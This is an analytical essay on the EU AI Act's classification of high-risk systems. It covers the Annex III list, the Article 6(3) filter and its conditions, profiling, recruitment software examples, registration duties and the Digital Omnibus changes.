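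Defenders of the present design can point to the checks after sale. Market surveillance authorities can order corrections, and some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, now through the market surveillance authority. But these checks may come too late for a rejected job applicant, who may never learn that an AI system was involved.

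### Can the list keep up with new harms?

A closed list gives providers certainty, but it can miss harms that nobody expected when the legislature wrote it. The usual reply is that the list can change. Article 112 requires the Commission to review it every year, and Article 7 allows the Commission to add, amend or remove uses by delegated act.

The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Software that ranks tenants for private landlords could probably qualify, because housing is arguably an essential private service. An AI companion that makes lonely users dependent on it fits none of the areas. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil society organisations, led by European Digital Rights, asked for a mechanism that could also add new areas. The final Act instead requires the Commission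 to consider every four years, starting in 2028, whether new areas are needed, and adding one takes ordinary legislation.

The EU can sometimes legislate quickly, as it did against "nudification" apps, which create fake sexual images of real people. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the final text of July 2026 included a ban on such apps. But the abuse was obvious and a large amending law was already under negotiation, so less visible harms may not get the same attention.

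The Commission has not yet used its power under Article 7 to change the list, and the draft guidelines describe that power without proposing any new uses. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Annex III, but it indirectly narrowed the entry on critical infrastructure. That entry covers "safety components", so the new limits on that term apply there too. AI that only saves electricity at a pumping station is now clearly off the list, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

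### How many systems are high-risk?

The best-known estimates of the share of AI systems that are high-risk date from before the Act was final. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15%. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 systems used in company departments such as purchasing and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

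Neither figure is a good guide to the law of 2026. The 106 systems were selected business uses, not a random sample of the market, and appliedAI worked from draft texts. The legislature has since settled the filter and narrowed the definition of a safety component, and both changes should lower the share of systems that count as high-risk. General-purpose assistants could raise it if the Commission keeps its broad reading of intended purpose. They also make any percentage harder to interpret, because an assistant with hundreds of millions of users counts as one system, just like a hiring tool bought by one company.

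## When does a listed use escape high-risk status?

An AI system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3) and does not profile people. This exemption, called the filter, is needed because the annex describes uses broadly. For example, a program that emails job applicants to confirm receipt of their CVs is part of recruitment, but it has no effect on who gets the job.

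Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. The article's four conditions describe tasks that normally have no such influence, and a system needs to meet only one of them. This exception applies only to the use route, so the maker of an AI safety component for a lift cannot rely on it.

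### The four conditions

**Narrow procedural tasks** include changing the format of data and sorting documents into fixed categories. One example in the European Commission's draft guidelines is a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. A visa office could also use AI to scan files, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. If the system labelled some documents "less useful" or hid them from the official, it would be making a value judgement and would lose the exemption.

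**Improving completed human work.** Recital 53 gives the example of AI that improves a text someone has already drafted. The Commission also accepts tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, but says an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. This condition is hard to apply literally, because if a tool finds an addition mistake in a benefits decision, the claimant's payment ought to change. A sensible reading is that the tool may point out the mistake, but an official must decide what to do about it.

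One exemption covers AI that finds patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The Commission accepts that AI can have a larger role here, because its findings may lead a person to replace the original decision. But people must have finished their own assessment first, and the system may only compare it with earlier ones, not propose a new result. Someone must also properly review the findings before changing a decision, so the system should flag and explain any discrepancy.

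Preparatory tasks typically include indexing, searching and linking files before someone assesses a case. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparatory, but one that recommends whether to grant the benefit does not, because it evaluates the particular case.

### Systems that profile people

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the definition has three elements:

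- the processing is automated;
- it uses personal data;
- its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

AI always meets the first element of profiling, which is automated processing. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if they are not the people the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its usual hiring patterns, and the system evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The system could meet the condition on decision patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A tool that audits past hiring decisions using only anonymised data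 is exempt.

The rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people makes little difference to software that scores or ranks people, which meets none of the four conditions for exemption anyway. It matters most for tools that detect decision patterns, because studying someone's decisions can easily become an evaluation of that person. Even recital 53's example of a teacher's grading may not escape high-risk status. If a system reports that a named teacher has started marking weak pupils more harshly, it arguably evaluates the teacher's performance at work. The safest course for a provider is to report on the decisions without identifying who made them.

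### Systems made of several parts

A provider might try to avoid high-risk status by dividing a system into parts that are each harmless. To prevent this, the European Commission would treat the parts as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual in a listed use. It would do the same for AI agents, which carry out linked actions with little supervision. For example, a recruiting agent might open emails, extract CVs, compare them with the job description and invite five people to interview. Most of these steps are clerical, but together they select job applicants.

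A component can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into outputs that influence the decision. But the draft is inconsistent about agents. Read literally, paragraph 90 rules out the exemption for every component of an agentic system, even one that only books meeting rooms. Paragraph 75 more sensibly limits this rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose.

The rule works well when one company supplies all the parts, because that company decides what the whole system is for. It is harder to apply when an employer connects one firm's CV reader to another firm's ranking software. The CV reader's supplier may not know about the connection. The CV reader should stay exempt if its supplier never offered it for use with ranking software, but the Commission's paragraphs on combined systems do not settle who must assess the combination.

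### Recruitment software in four versions

Suppose a software company is considering four versions of a product for employers.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs into structured fields | No | It organises information without judging applicants |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them | No | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Ranks applicants | Yes | The ranking influences who gets an interview, and the software profiles applicants |
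| Does all three | Yes | The parts work together to select applicants, so they count as one system |

Small changes could make the first two versions high-risk. A field for "leadership potential" contains an assessment, whereas one for "university degree" records a fact. If the software rejected incomplete applications instead of returning them, it would be deciding who remains in the competition. Selling the three functions as separate modules would not exempt the ranking tool, and the other two modules would also lose their exemption if the provider intended their output to be used in the ranking.

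The line between storing CVs and choosing among them is less clear. In its draft, the European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But it treats as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases for criteria set by a recruiter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database may get much the same list. The Commission may be distinguishing between finding words in a file and judging how well a person matches a job, but it does not explain this.

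### Do providers have to assess the risk separately?

In paragraph 88 of the draft, the European Commission writes that a system meeting one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains, and that there is no separate assessment of risk. It adds that the conditions must be interpreted narrowly, in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision. It is hard to see how a provider could apply that principle without assessing the system's influence.

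The wording of Article 6(3) supports the first statement, because the exemption applies where "any" of the conditions is fulfilled. The condition on decision patterns also supports it. A review prompted by the AI may change the decision, so this condition would achieve little if the provider also had to show that the system had no influence. The two statements are compatible if influence matters only in doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether a sorting task is "narrow".

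The Commission departs from this in its chapter on recruitment, where it in practice adds a separate assessment of risk. It considers it "key" to examine a tool's potential impact on candidates' careers, or the risk of discrimination, when deciding whether the tool meets a condition.

The Commission regards the four conditions as exhaustive, so low risk alone does not exempt a system. Article 6(6) supports this reading. It allows the Commission to add conditions if there is reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. That power would hardly be necessary if providers could already exempt such systems themselves.

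### Does the filter release too little?

Providers could object that the Commission interprets the conditions so narrowly that few useful products qualify. The draft's 20 practical examples for recruitment offer some evidence for this. Nine are high-risk, six are outside the Annex III entry and five are exempt under the filter. The exempt tools check professional licences against official registers, organise CVs, schedule interviews, audit past hiring decisions and acknowledge applications, and none assesses how suitable a current applicant is.

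This narrowness is mostly the legislature's choice, though. The examples in recital 53, such as detecting duplicates and indexing files, are just as modest. EU courts also generally interpret exceptions narrowly, as the Commission does here.

The objection is stronger for software that writes job descriptions. The European Commission exempts it if a recruiter supplies the tasks and the necessary qualifications, but not if the software works out the qualifications from a general description of the job. The Commission is concerned that requirements based on past recruitment could discriminate against disadvantaged groups. That risk is real, but a recruiter can correct the draft before any applicant sees it, so the full high-risk duties seem excessive for a tool that does nothing else.

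The draft's examples are already likely to affect what companies do. In *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, the law firm Gowling WLG (2026) advises most businesses to use the draft as a roadmap.

### What the provider must still do

The provider and deployer of an exempt system have none of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and give it to a national authority on request. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain:

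- why the system falls under Annex III;
- which condition it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile people.

Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database before sale. No authority has to approve the exemption first.

A program that only confirms receipt of job applications still needs this paperwork, because the Commission considers it a listed use that the filter exempts from high-risk status. A tool that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording doesn't need it, because the Commission places the tool outside the recruitment entry.

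### What authorities can do about a wrong exemption

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempt system if it has sufficient reason to believe the system is high-risk. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority must order the provider to comply with the Act and can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

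A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements also faces a fine, even if it later complies. The usual maximum applies, which is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But it will be difficult to prove that a provider meant to avoid the rules rather than made a mistake. The best evidence may be the written assessment, which the provider itself wrote.

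The penalties for failing to document an exemption or register an exempt system are less certain, because Article 99(4) does not list these failures among the breaches that carry its maximum fine. For most systems, the penalty depends on national law. But for systems the AI Office supervises, Parliament and Council have allowed it to impose fines up to the same maximum for breaches of any applicable provision. Two companies that fail to register similar tools could therefore face very different fines.

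### How the filter entered the Act

In December 2022, the Council proposed amending the Commission's text to exempt listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 also limited high-risk status to listed systems that posed a significant risk, but it would have required providers claiming an exemption to notify an authority, which could object within three months.

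The negotiators then moved towards a list of conditions that providers would apply themselves. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called for this filter to be removed because companies could decide whether the high-risk rules applied to them. Euractiv reported in October 2023 that Parliament's legal service had also warned of legal uncertainty and thought the filter conflicted with the Act's aim of addressing the risks of these systems. The final Act kept the filter but combined it with the bar on profiling, the written assessment and registration.

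### The dispute over registration

In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems and keeping only the written assessment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026. They argued that the change would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions wrongly.

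Parliament and Council kept the duty to register, which recital 22 of the Digital Omnibus describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed the requirements for providers to submit a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* contains the 2024 wording of both requirements, in points 7 and 9.

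The remaining items, listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, include the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, whether it is still on the market, and which condition the provider relies on. The public will therefore see that a hiring tool's provider claims the tool does only preparatory work, but not the reasons for that claim. A job applicant in Spain will not be able to tell from the entry whether the tool is available there. National authorities will no longer get this information from the database either, although they can request the full assessment once they suspect a problem.

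Removing point 7 saves providers very little work, because they must already explain the exemption in their written assessment. Removing point 9 is easier to justify for online software offered throughout the EU.

For systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Article 49(4) has never required that section to include the condition the provider relies on or the provider's reasons.

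### Should providers judge their own exemptions?

The objection from 2023 is still persuasive. A provider that checks its own high-risk system must at least meet the Act's requirements, whereas a provider that exempts its system decides that those requirements do not apply. A wrong decision also removes the deployer's duties, including an employer's duty to inform workers before using the system.

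Requiring approval for every exemption would be a poor solution, because authorities would spend much of their time on interview schedulers and similar tools. Parliament's 2023 version would have meant less work for authorities, who would have had to respond only if they disagreed. But they would still have needed enough staff to read the notifications, and many member states were late in setting up their authorities.

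If authorities step in only after a product is on sale, they need some way to notice doubtful exemptions. A summary of the provider's reasons would help journalists, unions and competitors spot these exemptions. The summaries would also give the Commission some of the evidence it needs under Article 6(7), which requires it to delete a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that people would otherwise be less well protected. Restoring point 7 would therefore be an improvement that takes little effort.
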